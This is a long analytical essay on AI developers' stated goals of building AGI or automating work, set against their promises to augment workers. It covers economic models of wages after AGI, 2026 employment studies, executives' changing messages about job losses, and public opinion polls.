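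Its founders openly measured their market in wages, at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. SpaceX did not state that its estimate includes wages, though it must. Besiroglu conceded that wages might fall but said that people have other sources of income, such as rents, dividends and government welfare. His reassurance roughly describes the "dole" that Zuckerberg warned about.

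Mechanize is tiny beside Google or Meta, and its announcement attracted plenty of outrage, but its early backers included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. His investment suggests that he didn't see the founders' goal as a reason not to invest, though it doesn't prove that he shares the goal, and it doesn't bind Google.

### Different customers, different candor

The table sets the four companies side by side.

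| Company | Stated goal | Main source of money | Message about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI with all human cognitive abilities, at any level of autonomy | Google's advertisers, and businesses that buy its AI | New and better jobs in the near term, uncharted territory after AGI |
| Meta | A personal superintelligence for everyone | Advertisers | More jobs, if people's abilities outrun automation |
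| xAI | Understanding the universe, with AGI on the way | SpaceX's other businesses and investors, and customers for its AI | Work will become optional |
| Mechanize | Automating all work | Investors and AI developers | Wages may fall, but people have other income |

Google DeepMind's definition of AGI can include a tool and OpenAI's can't, but this difference matters less than it seems to, because both companies sell agents that take over office tasks. An employer deciding whether to replace a clerk will look at what the agent can do and what it costs, not which definition it meets.

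A company's audience is a better guide to what it says about replacing workers. Smith, in Noahpinion, suggests that talk of replacing people may appeal to corporate customers and to investors hoping to eliminate labor costs, but eventually turns the public against the industry. Google and Meta need billions of people to keep using their free products, so they have the most to lose from frightening the public. Mechanize has almost no dealings with the public. Musk fits this pattern less well because he also sells cars and internet service to consumers, but he was raising money for a company that investors were supposed to value mainly for its AI.

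Musk and Mechanize are more candid than Google or Meta about where they think AI is going, but their candor does little for people who can't afford the transition. For a clerk deciding what to do next year, Hassabis's modest remark about entry-level jobs and internships is probably more useful than Musk's forecast for the 2040s. A Meta employee would have learned more from Project OT's planning documents than from either of Zuckerberg's essays.

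## Whether the arguments for compatibility hold

Optimists and pessimists about AI and jobs often don't contradict each other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about employment and found that in 63% of them, one person could consistently hold both conclusions. When guests contradicted each other, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, and fewer than a tenth were about present facts. Optimists mostly expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, while many pessimists expected it to break that pattern because it can take over thinking itself.

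A company's promise to help workers is therefore compatible with building AGI only if people still have well-paid work once AGI exists, or if the promise covers only the years before. The usual arguments for compatibility support the promise much better for the years before AGI than for the years after.

### Nine hours out of ten

The Jevons argument is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose a set of accounts takes ten hours of labor, and AI does nine hours of that work at negligible cost. If labor was the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, the price falls to a tenth of what it was. Buyers then purchase 10^*e* times as much, where *e* is the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly they respond to price. Since each set of accounts now needs a tenth of the labor, total hours change by a factor of 10^(*e* − 1).

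| Elasticity *e* | AI does 9 of the 10 hours | AI does 9.9 hours | AI does all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 0 |

The Jevons argument works when *e* is above 1. It may be above 1 for software, as Altman argued in 2023, but it probably isn't for bookkeeping.

The last column is zero at every elasticity. In a trade with elastic demand, employment peaks just before the machine can do the last of the work. If programming is such a trade, the number of programmers could triple and then triple again, and no one could infer from that growth whether AI will eventually do the whole job.

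The example also assumes that wages stay the same and that buyers respond as strongly to the last price cut as to the first. The assumption that labor is the only cost matters most. If labor is half the cost, automating nine tenths of the work cuts the price by only 45%. Total hours then fall by about three quarters even when *e* is 1.5, and *e* would have to be about 3.9 to keep them from falling. However, the example leaves out how customers spend the money they save, which may employ people in other trades.

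### New tasks, judgment and tools

New kinds of work could also replace the old. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argues that more code will mean more security risks and so more security staff, and that AI-written legal documents will mean more disputes and more lawyers. Noahpinion calls this "probably correct — at least for now". That seems right, but Amodei's objection applies in the long run. The extra security reviews of AI-written code will create jobs only if people do them better or more cheaply than another AI.

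Some of this new work already exists on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year while average pay per contract fell 13%. Together, those figures mean that total pay for this kind of work rose by about 65%. But most of the new work doesn't seem to be going to beginners. Nearly half of the AI-related IT projects called for expert-level experience, and the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026.

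Perhaps people will keep the work of judgment and direction. In the Jevons example, judgment is the tenth hour, and there is decent evidence that AI can't do all of it yet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI run the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects to a professional standard. They tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the AI judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with a good-looking picture made by an image generator, and a reviewer had to open the model to notice the problem.

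That is a good reason to employ reviewers today. But the AI judge failed mainly because agents are still clumsy at operating professional software, a problem developers are trying hard to fix. The judge also ranked the models in roughly the right order, and an AI critic that sent work back for revision improved the results. People could still keep the final say as a right, but that wouldn't require many paid employees.

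The idea that AI will stay a personal tool has a different weakness, because the customer can have the tool too. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of Upwork by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, covering 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. In those categories, a freelancer's education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful.

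Those freelancers could use ChatGPT as freely as their clients could. Some have benefited. Huxiu mentions a senior marketing consultant who doubled her number of clients and raised her hourly rate by 20%. For many others, ChatGPT has made their skills harder to sell. Access to the tool helps a worker most when she also has something else that clients want and can't easily get.

### What has happened to jobs so far

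Payroll records give the best picture of how AI has affected employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, through June 2026, and found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. OpenAI cited an earlier version of this Stanford study in its 2025 jobs paper.

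Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay hardly changed.

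Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations by how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where use was mostly automation, and was flat or rising where use mostly complemented the worker. Workers over 40 saw small gains where use was complementary. This is the most direct evidence that augmentation and automation affect employment differently, although it depends on how Anthropic classifies conversations, which is imperfect.

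It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. For young workers, the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI was about 18 percentage points. It halves when the researchers adjust for how many workers in each occupation went to college. With all their main controls, it is 8 points and could be due to chance. More and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators, not causal estimates. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, also attributes the tough job market for new graduates only partly to AI. New graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

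*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a study of 21,559 American firms, suggests the opposite. It matched payments to AI vendors through Ramp, a business-payments company, with workforce records from Revelio Labs. It counted a firm as an adopter once the firm had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, and compared adopters with firms that adopted later.

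Firms that spent heavily on AI, about $34 per employee per month on average, grew their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years relative to later adopters. Their entry-level headcount grew 12%. Firms that spent lightly, about $3 per employee, saw no significant change. Altman made a similar argument to CNBC, saying that the most aggressive adopters he knows are also hiring the most, according to ifeng's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026).

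This is good evidence that a firm can use a lot of AI and still hire, including junior staff, but weaker evidence that AI caused the hiring. The heavy spenders were already growing quickly before they adopted AI, and their headcount differed significantly from the comparison firms' in three of the eleven earlier months checked. A startup that has just raised money may buy AI and hire people for the same reason. It may also take customers from a competitor that then has to shrink, and the study wouldn't show the connection.

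The 1,664 heavy spenders were also small, with an average of 27 employees. Together they employed only about 44,000 people before they adopted AI, compared with roughly 770,000 at the light spenders. Most people in the study whose employers adopted AI therefore worked at firms where adoption made no measurable difference to headcount.

The two studies don't contradict each other, since small technology firms can hire juniors while larger employers stop recruiting young accountants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite work by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues that found no broad employment decline in jobs exposed to AI. McCrory's synthesis at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. S&P Global found in a survey of employers that firms adopt AI mainly to raise productivity rather than to cut staff, although larger firms increasingly expect a net loss of jobs.

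So the augmentation message fairly describes what AI has done for most experienced workers up to mid-2026, though it is doubtful for people starting out. But all of this evidence comes from a period when AI still needed a person for part of nearly every job. It covers only the first two columns of the Jevons table, and we can't infer from it what happens in the last.

### Work for everyone, at some wage

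Amodei doubts that comparative advantage will protect wages once AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour, one AI server can do 1,000 bank reconciliations or write 100 financial reports, while a clerk can do two reconciliations or write a tenth of a report. The server is 500 times faster at reconciliations and 1,000 times faster at reports, so the clerk has a comparative advantage in reconciliations and should do those, freeing the server for reports.

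In an hour she saves 1/500 of an hour of server time, or about seven seconds. If the server rents for $50 an hour, her employer will pay at most 10 cents for that. Comparative advantage guarantees that her work is worth something, but not that she can live on it. She would earn $20 an hour only if the server rented for $10,000 an hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a whole economy on this logic. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AGI can do every kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. For any type of work *ω*, the amount that gets done is

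*X*(*ω*) = *L*(*ω*) + *Q*(*ω*)/*α*(*ω*)

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is computing, and *α* is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of human work.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. If the amount of it stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is work that people value but that growth doesn't depend on. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists may be examples.

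In this model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people can still work alongside it. Comparative advantage suggests leaving some of that work entirely to people, but the number of people is roughly fixed while computing keeps growing, so the human part would limit growth in everything else. Eventually, it becomes worthwhile to use computing for that part too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing.

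Once AI does all the bottleneck work, an hour of a person's time is worth the computing it saves. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *A* is what a unit of computing can produce and *H* is all human labor, measured by the computing it would take to replace it. Each worker then earns *A* times her own part of *H*. In the clerk's case, *A* is $50 for a server-hour and her part is 1/500 of a server-hour, which gives the same 10 cents.

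Workers would move to whatever work is hardest to replace. If calming an angry supplier on the phone would take the AI 0.4 server-hours for each hour of her time, she should do that instead and earn $20 an hour. Nobody knows what these numbers will be for real jobs. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) offers a hint from Ramp's data, in which firms spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from their spending on online freelancers. If three cents of AI replaced a dollar of labor, work that now pays $30 an hour could pay at most 90 cents. That ceiling is probably too low, since some firms may have bought less work rather than replacing it with AI.

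The labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls toward zero even if wages don't. Suppose all human labor is equivalent to 100 units of computing. When the economy has 100 units of actual computing, workers receive half of all income. When it has 900, they receive a tenth, and when it has 9,900, they receive a hundredth. Their pay never changes, so the growth goes to whoever owns the computers.

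However, Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because any group of workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. For example, the clerk's pay for an hour's work now buys up to a fifth of a financial report, while she could write only a tenth of one in that time on her own.

But that guarantee is for workers as a group. Anyone whose skill is scarce now could lose a lot. Restrepo finds that if AI takes over tasks as soon as it can do them, automating the last task a skill is good for pushes its wage down. The guarantee also requires that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo replies that AI should help expand the supply of both, and that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources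 would still rise. A rise in that total doesn't help workers who own no land or other scarce resources if their wages fall.

If Restrepo is right, a company could build AGI and truthfully say that people will still have jobs, and perhaps even that average pay will rise. But it could not promise that workers will keep their share of what the economy produces, or that any particular worker's pay will cover her rent.

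### Paying for a person

Alex Imas is an economist at the University of Chicago and, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Imas*, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. He thinks some work will remain valuable because a human does it. He calls this the relational sector, and said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it covers goods and services that are valuable partly because "a human was in the loop". His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, chefs and tailors.

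In *What will be scarce?*, Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. He points out that as food got cheaper, people got richer and wanted different things, not just more food. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services very cheap, he expects everyone's spending to shift toward things like these.

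Imas has some experimental evidence that people care who made a thing. In one experiment, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one. In another, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others couldn't have it. These experiments support his claim about art and luxury goods, but they are weaker evidence about nursing, because a patient doesn't value a nurse for being unavailable to others.

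Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, replied in the comments on the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer, spend almost nothing on them. He thinks this is mostly because new technology kept giving people other things to buy. AI will presumably lead to many more of them. Smith is also doubtful, because people already pay extra for a Waymo to avoid dealing with a human driver.

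Imas accepts that labor's share of income may shrink but argues that it won't fall to zero. He mainly disagrees with Restrepo about whether enough computing can make up for the absence of a human. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is as good as the best therapists in the world, and he doubts that anyone would insist on a person. If Imas is right, some patients would, because they are paying for a person's attention and no amount of computing can turn an AI into a person. In that case, *α* is infinite for that work, and Restrepo's result doesn't apply to it.

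Imas is probably right about some work, but there probably won't be enough of it for everyone. By his count, nearly 50 million Americans already work in these fields. If accountants and programmers joined them in large numbers, pay would fall unless demand grew just as fast. The displaced workers would also have less to spend on therapists and tailors. Imas limits his argument to rich countries, since poor ones that depend on exporting standard goods may not have the income to make the switch.

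The human-contact argument is still the best case for well-paid work after AGI, and it fits the word "most" in the Charter, but it has little to do with companies' promise to augment office workers. AI hasn't augmented a bookkeeper who becomes a fitness instructor because AI does the books, even though she has found another job.

### How long the promise lasts

Every argument so far works better before AGI than after it. The remaining defense is that the two claims concern different times, since AI helps people now and AGI comes later. This is logically sound, but its value to a worker depends on how long AGI takes to arrive.

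The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of the pace. It consists of 240 real projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects come from fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone, for up to 24 hours in the 2026 tests. Human judges then decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

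When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026. The models tested by mid-2026 did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the successes are not confined to short jobs.

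The cost of using AI is falling too. An average project was worth $600, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. At its 15.8% success rate, each acceptable result would cost as much as $949, so a client would often have been better off hiring the freelancer. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would bring the cost down to at most $363. These estimates are rough, since AI may do better on the cheaper projects and the client still has to check the work. But they show how quickly a job can become unsafe in Restrepo's sense, which depends on the cost of replacing the worker.

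The index is a better guide to AGI than the employment studies because the agent has to finish the work without a person. GDPval, OpenAI's test comparing models with professionals, requires less independence. But completing 41.3% of freelance projects is not the same as being able to do 41.3% of jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't imply the full automation of a profession. A freelancer hired to redraw a floor plan gets a brief, while an accountant often has to work out what the problem is.

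Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, goes further and argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) distinguishes what AI can do from what happens when people try to use it. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy only after a series of steps that followed the scientific discovery. He expects jobs to change radically and thinks AI will mostly amplify people with good judgment and taste.

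Considerable evidence supports this argument. Meta had some of the best agents in the world and still couldn't use them to replace most of the staff it had in mind. Many businesses have barely started using AI. Kharazian and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys in which only 17% to 20% of American firms used it in early 2026, although surveys of executives give much higher figures. Even if OpenAI met its Charter's definition of AGI tomorrow, most accounting clerks would not immediately lose their jobs.

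But Narayanan's claim is about sudden change, and a clerk can also lose her career gradually. The fall in young people's employment took more than three years and involved no milestone. He also makes an exception for a future break in the pattern, such as AI that improves itself, though he says he isn't very worried about it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to automate AI research, and if they succeed, the history of electricity becomes a less reliable guide.

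Restrepo's model suggests why the timing is hard to predict. If computing stays scarce, employers automate one task at a time, starting with those that take the least computing, and wages adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, employers adopt each new ability as soon as it works, and pay for the affected skill can drop suddenly. The real transition could be slow for nurses and abrupt for bookkeepers. That would be consistent with Narayanan's claim, since not everyone would lose their job at once.

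Narayanan warns that people who bet on being replaced may waste the best time in history to build skills. People who wrongly bet on not being replaced also lose out, especially if they borrow money to train for a job that is about to shrink. A student who starts an accounting degree in 2026 will probably want to work into the 2070s. OpenAI has set a target date of March 2028 for its automated researcher, but it has not estimated how long it can keep its promise to augment accountants.

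## Why the message changed in 2026 and whether the public believes it

Between May and July 2026, several technology executives who had forecast large job losses began to talk about productivity and new work instead. Press coverage made this change look more uniform than it was.

| Speaker | Earlier claim | Later claim | Did he change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (2023) | AI has eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he expected (May 2026) | Yes, about the pace |
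| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | The industry should "be straight up" about who may lose out (2025) | Some of the talk is "not necessarily responsible" (by June 2026) | Yes |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | AI models are "fundamentally labor-replacing tools" (2024), and most office tasks will go within 18 months (February 2026) | He meant tasks, not jobs (June 2026) | Partly |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | AI will shrink Amazon's staff (2025) | AI can create jobs (February 2026) | Yes, but months earlier |
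| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (May 2025) | The last 10% of a job expands (May 2026), but lasting job loss is "a decent possibility" (June 2026) | No, though he became less certain |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI will create more jobs (July 2025) | AI kills tasks, not jobs (July 2026) | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Rivals want to automate all valuable work (July 2025) | There will be more jobs if people's abilities outrun automation (June 2026) | No |

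Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, changed his message the most. In 2025 he wanted the industry to be frank about which groups of workers AI might displace. A year later he complained that careless talk has consequences and said the industry had to explain why AI would be "really good" for people and their families, according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*.

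Gizmodo also says Huang changed his position. In 2025 he said that nobody should have to program, and in 2026 he warned that scaring people away from programming would leave the world short of software engineers. Those remarks are hard to reconcile, but Huang was already predicting more jobs in 2025. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) counts Amodei among the executives who backtracked, although Amodei's main argument barely changed. A good explanation therefore has to account for why OpenAI and Microsoft softened their message while Anthropic mostly kept its own.

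### The job losses that didn't come

The labor economist David Autor offered two explanations in a Wall Street Journal article of July 6. The first, quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*, is that executives may have noticed that the labor market wasn't changing "as rapidly as they expected". Altman gave much the same reason in Sydney, and the employment data support it, at least for experienced workers.

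But the labor market had been calm for years by then, so this doesn't explain why executives changed their message in the spring of 2026. Amodei had the same data, some of it from his own economists, and still thought lasting job loss was possible. A slow start is a good reason to postpone a forecast, but a weaker reason to announce, as Altman did, that OpenAI aims to build tools and not replacements, because that is a claim about the company's goals.

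Executives outside the AI industry also seem to expect fewer job losses than before. PYMNTS, citing the Journal, reports that the share of chief executives who expect AI to cause major job losses fell from 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. The figures come from EY-Parthenon, a consulting business that surveys 1,200 chief executives of large companies in 21 countries.

Expectations of job cuts from AI probably fell, but the 20% figure measures expected reductions in hiring, not headcount. In January 2026, EY's *CEOs double down on AI, transformation and M&A to drive growth* (2026) reported that the share of respondents who thought AI investment would reduce headcount fell from 46% in January 2025 to 24% in December 2025. In May, EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026) reported that 20% expected "a reduction in hiring". Neither press release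 mentions *major* job losses.

EY-Parthenon's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026) gives the survey's full results. The survey asked how AI would change each company's workforce strategy over the next three years and allowed at most two answers from a list of seven. The only answer about needing fewer people was "Reducing hiring in certain roles", so a chief executive who planned to dismiss accountants had no answer that fit. One who expected to redesign jobs, retrain staff and hire fewer accountants could report only two of those changes.

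That leaves the fall from 46% to 24%, which was over by December 2025. Altman spoke in Sydney about five months later, so his reassurance can't have calmed these executives. He and they were more likely reacting to the same uneventful year.

In another survey, 44% of 750 finance chiefs at American firms planned some AI-related job cuts (Fortune, 2026). Both results can be right, because this survey counted any cuts, while respondents to the other had to choose their top two changes. But quoting only the 20% understates how many firms expect to need fewer people.

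Some of the companies with a softer message were also cutting staff. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January, Meta cut about 8,000 in May, and Microsoft announced almost 5,000 cuts around the time of the Journal's article, according to Tech Brew. Amazon said its cuts were unrelated to using AI, ifeng reports. If so, the cuts that Jassy predicted AI would cause are presumably still to come.

### An unpopular product

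Autor's other explanation was that executives may have realized it was "simply bad business" to say that their product would destroy the economy. AI is unpopular. In an NBC poll cited by Gizmodo, 26% of people viewed it positively and nearly twice as many viewed it negatively.

But public concern about AI rose well before executives changed their message. Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. If national opinion was the main reason for the change in message, the industry took three years to respond.

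The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Students at several graduation ceremonies in 2026 booed when speakers mentioned AI, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded with a blog post accepting that "People will insist on having a say" in how AI is used.

Opponents also found a way to hurt AI companies more than bad polls do, by blocking the data centers the companies need to train models and keep growing. According to Gizmodo, local campaigns against data centers have been surprisingly successful. In May, protesters gathered at the Utah State Capitol to oppose one that would cover about 40,000 acres. By October, most Americans opposed building more data centers, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

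This makes public hostility a believable reason for the change, and one that fits 2026 better than the national polls alone would suggest. But Anthropic needs data centers as much as OpenAI does, and Amodei explicitly rejected the idea that the industry's problem was its marketing.

### Investors and politicians

The companies' plans to sell shares, which cynics cite to explain the more reassuring message, do not explain Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidential paperwork in early June. Within days of filing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) calls this suggestion a "bombshell". Amodei's essay about lasting job losses came out the same month.

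It isn't clear which message investors would prefer. They might worry about a backlash, but they might also pay more for a company whose software can replace paid workers, and both SpaceX and Anthropic prepared to pitch markets too large to be made up of software budgets alone. Investors' interests are therefore a weak explanation for either a frightening message or a soothing one, since they could explain both about equally well.

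The backlash became a bigger concern for investors during the year. SpaceX's prospectus, published in May, didn't focus on public sentiment, Gizmodo notes, but investors expected Anthropic's to do so by October. OpenAI may have anticipated the problem in the spring, but there is no direct evidence that its bankers or lawyers asked Altman to sound more cheerful.

The threat from politicians was more immediate. In his May essay for Noahpinion, Noah Smith describes Senator Bernie Sanders' warnings about catastrophic risk and reports that President Trump was considering government review of new models before their release. Several senators had proposed bills that would have federal agencies explore "potential nationalization" of AI. Smith concedes that neither Sanders nor Trump was mainly trying to protect jobs, but argues that the industry had good reason to stop looking like a job-killer when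 it was about to negotiate its relationship with the government.

His essay quotes Samuel Hammond, of the think tank FAI, as saying that nationalization "becomes potentially imperative" if AI displaces so many workers that a handful of companies run most of the economy. An executive who wants to keep his company private therefore has a reason to play down that forecast. But Amodei was in the same position, and in June he asked that the government have the power to block dangerous models, including his own.

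### OpenAI's rival

Smith's remaining theory is that OpenAI wanted to distinguish itself from Anthropic, which had recently overtaken it in revenue and probably in valuation. Amodei was the best-known forecaster of job losses. If voters and office workers saw him as a threat, OpenAI could present itself as the company that wants to help them. Altman called chief executives who predict that AI will take people's jobs "tone-deaf", and in Sydney he also set himself apart from other AI companies on job losses.

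Unlike the others, this theory has the advantage of predicting that the two companies would move apart. The slow labor market, the hostile public, the share sales and the politicians affected both companies. The theory fits Suleyman less well, although Microsoft also competes with Anthropic for business customers. Smith himself presents it as one theory that people were passing around.

Perhaps the executives changed their minds. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told the Journal that there had been too much hype early on. According to ifeng, Altman told CNBC that the industry had underestimated the power of putting people at the center of everything. He may have been describing a lesson about the economy or about marketing.

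When the message changed, the job losses had mostly not appeared and public opinion had already turned, in 2023. OpenAI became more reassuring as it prepared to sell shares, but Anthropic did not. Outsiders can check these facts, whereas explanations based on political fear, rivalry or sincere belief rest on guesses about motive. Internal messages could settle some of this, as Microsoft's emails about OpenAI did when they came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Until such messages emerge, a company's plans are the best available evidence of what its leaders believe, and OpenAI kept its March 2028 target for an automated researcher.

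Altman probably changed his message for a mix of reasons. The quiet labor market gave him an honest reason to revise a short-term forecast. Public anger, political risk and Anthropic's success gave him reasons to publicize the revision and to add a promise about OpenAI's purpose that employment figures could not support.

### How the companies describe the future

Scholars who study technology companies' rhetoric would see less of a change in 2026. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis to compare two essays from the fall of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). This method examines how a text's wording, framing and omissions support the position of the person or institution behind it.

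Besides the habit of admitting a risk and then absorbing it into an optimistic story, Barkett finds three moves in both essays:

- Each writer excuses himself from the charge of hype. Amodei says he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the end of most cancer and a doubled human lifespan.
- Each makes AGI look like the next step in history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in a few lines and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
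- Each makes his own company seem indispensable without mentioning its customers, competitors or investors. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm.

Barkett concludes that the essays are claims to authority. They present a future that only a few companies can deliver, which makes it seem natural for those companies to be in charge of it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have different cultures, so Barkett would expect their visions to differ more than they do. The resemblance suggests that the rhetoric comes at least partly from the position the companies are in.

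The readings of individual passages are mostly convincing, though Barkett wrongly calls "deep learning worked" a passive construction. The larger conclusion is less secure. Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the resemblance, but doesn't compare the essays with any by people who don't run AI companies. An optimistic biologist or the head of a solar company might make the same moves, and those moves would then belong to a style of writing about technology rather than to AGI developers in particular. The method also can't show how readers respond, which Barkett leaves to future research.

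In their companies' 2026 essays on jobs, Altman left out his warnings about wages, while Amodei kept his. But Altman still promised everyone a personal AGI, and Amodei still considered stopping the technology untenable, so both continued to treat its arrival as more or less settled. Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated slowdown fits Barkett's pattern less well, because it implies that people can choose the pace of AI.

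Legislators hear the same kind of rhetoric. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach finds that they used stories about AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation, and dismissed the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

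Leach borrows a precedent from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organization representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people saw the critics as enemies of progress and so gave little thought to their losses. When critics are seen that way, people can dismiss a worker's objection without examining it. But the hearings took place before the message changed, and Leach's study is about how people frame AI governance, not whether the public trusts what executives say about jobs.

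### What Americans expect

Polls on AI are sensitive to wording, and some use poor samples. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. He notes that one such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

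All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the question. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, and only 9% of respondents in each of the Pew and Gallup surveys chose the positive one. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% expected more good while 55% expected more harm.

The table covers the questions closest to the companies' promises. It also draws on two October articles, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026).

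| Question to US adults | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the U.S. over the next 20 years? | Pew, 3,488 adults, June 22–28, 2026 (McClain and Park) | Fewer 71%, more 5%, not much difference 10%, not sure 14% |
| Is AI in the U.S. developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, September 24–28, 2026 (Labow) | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8%, about right 25% or so |
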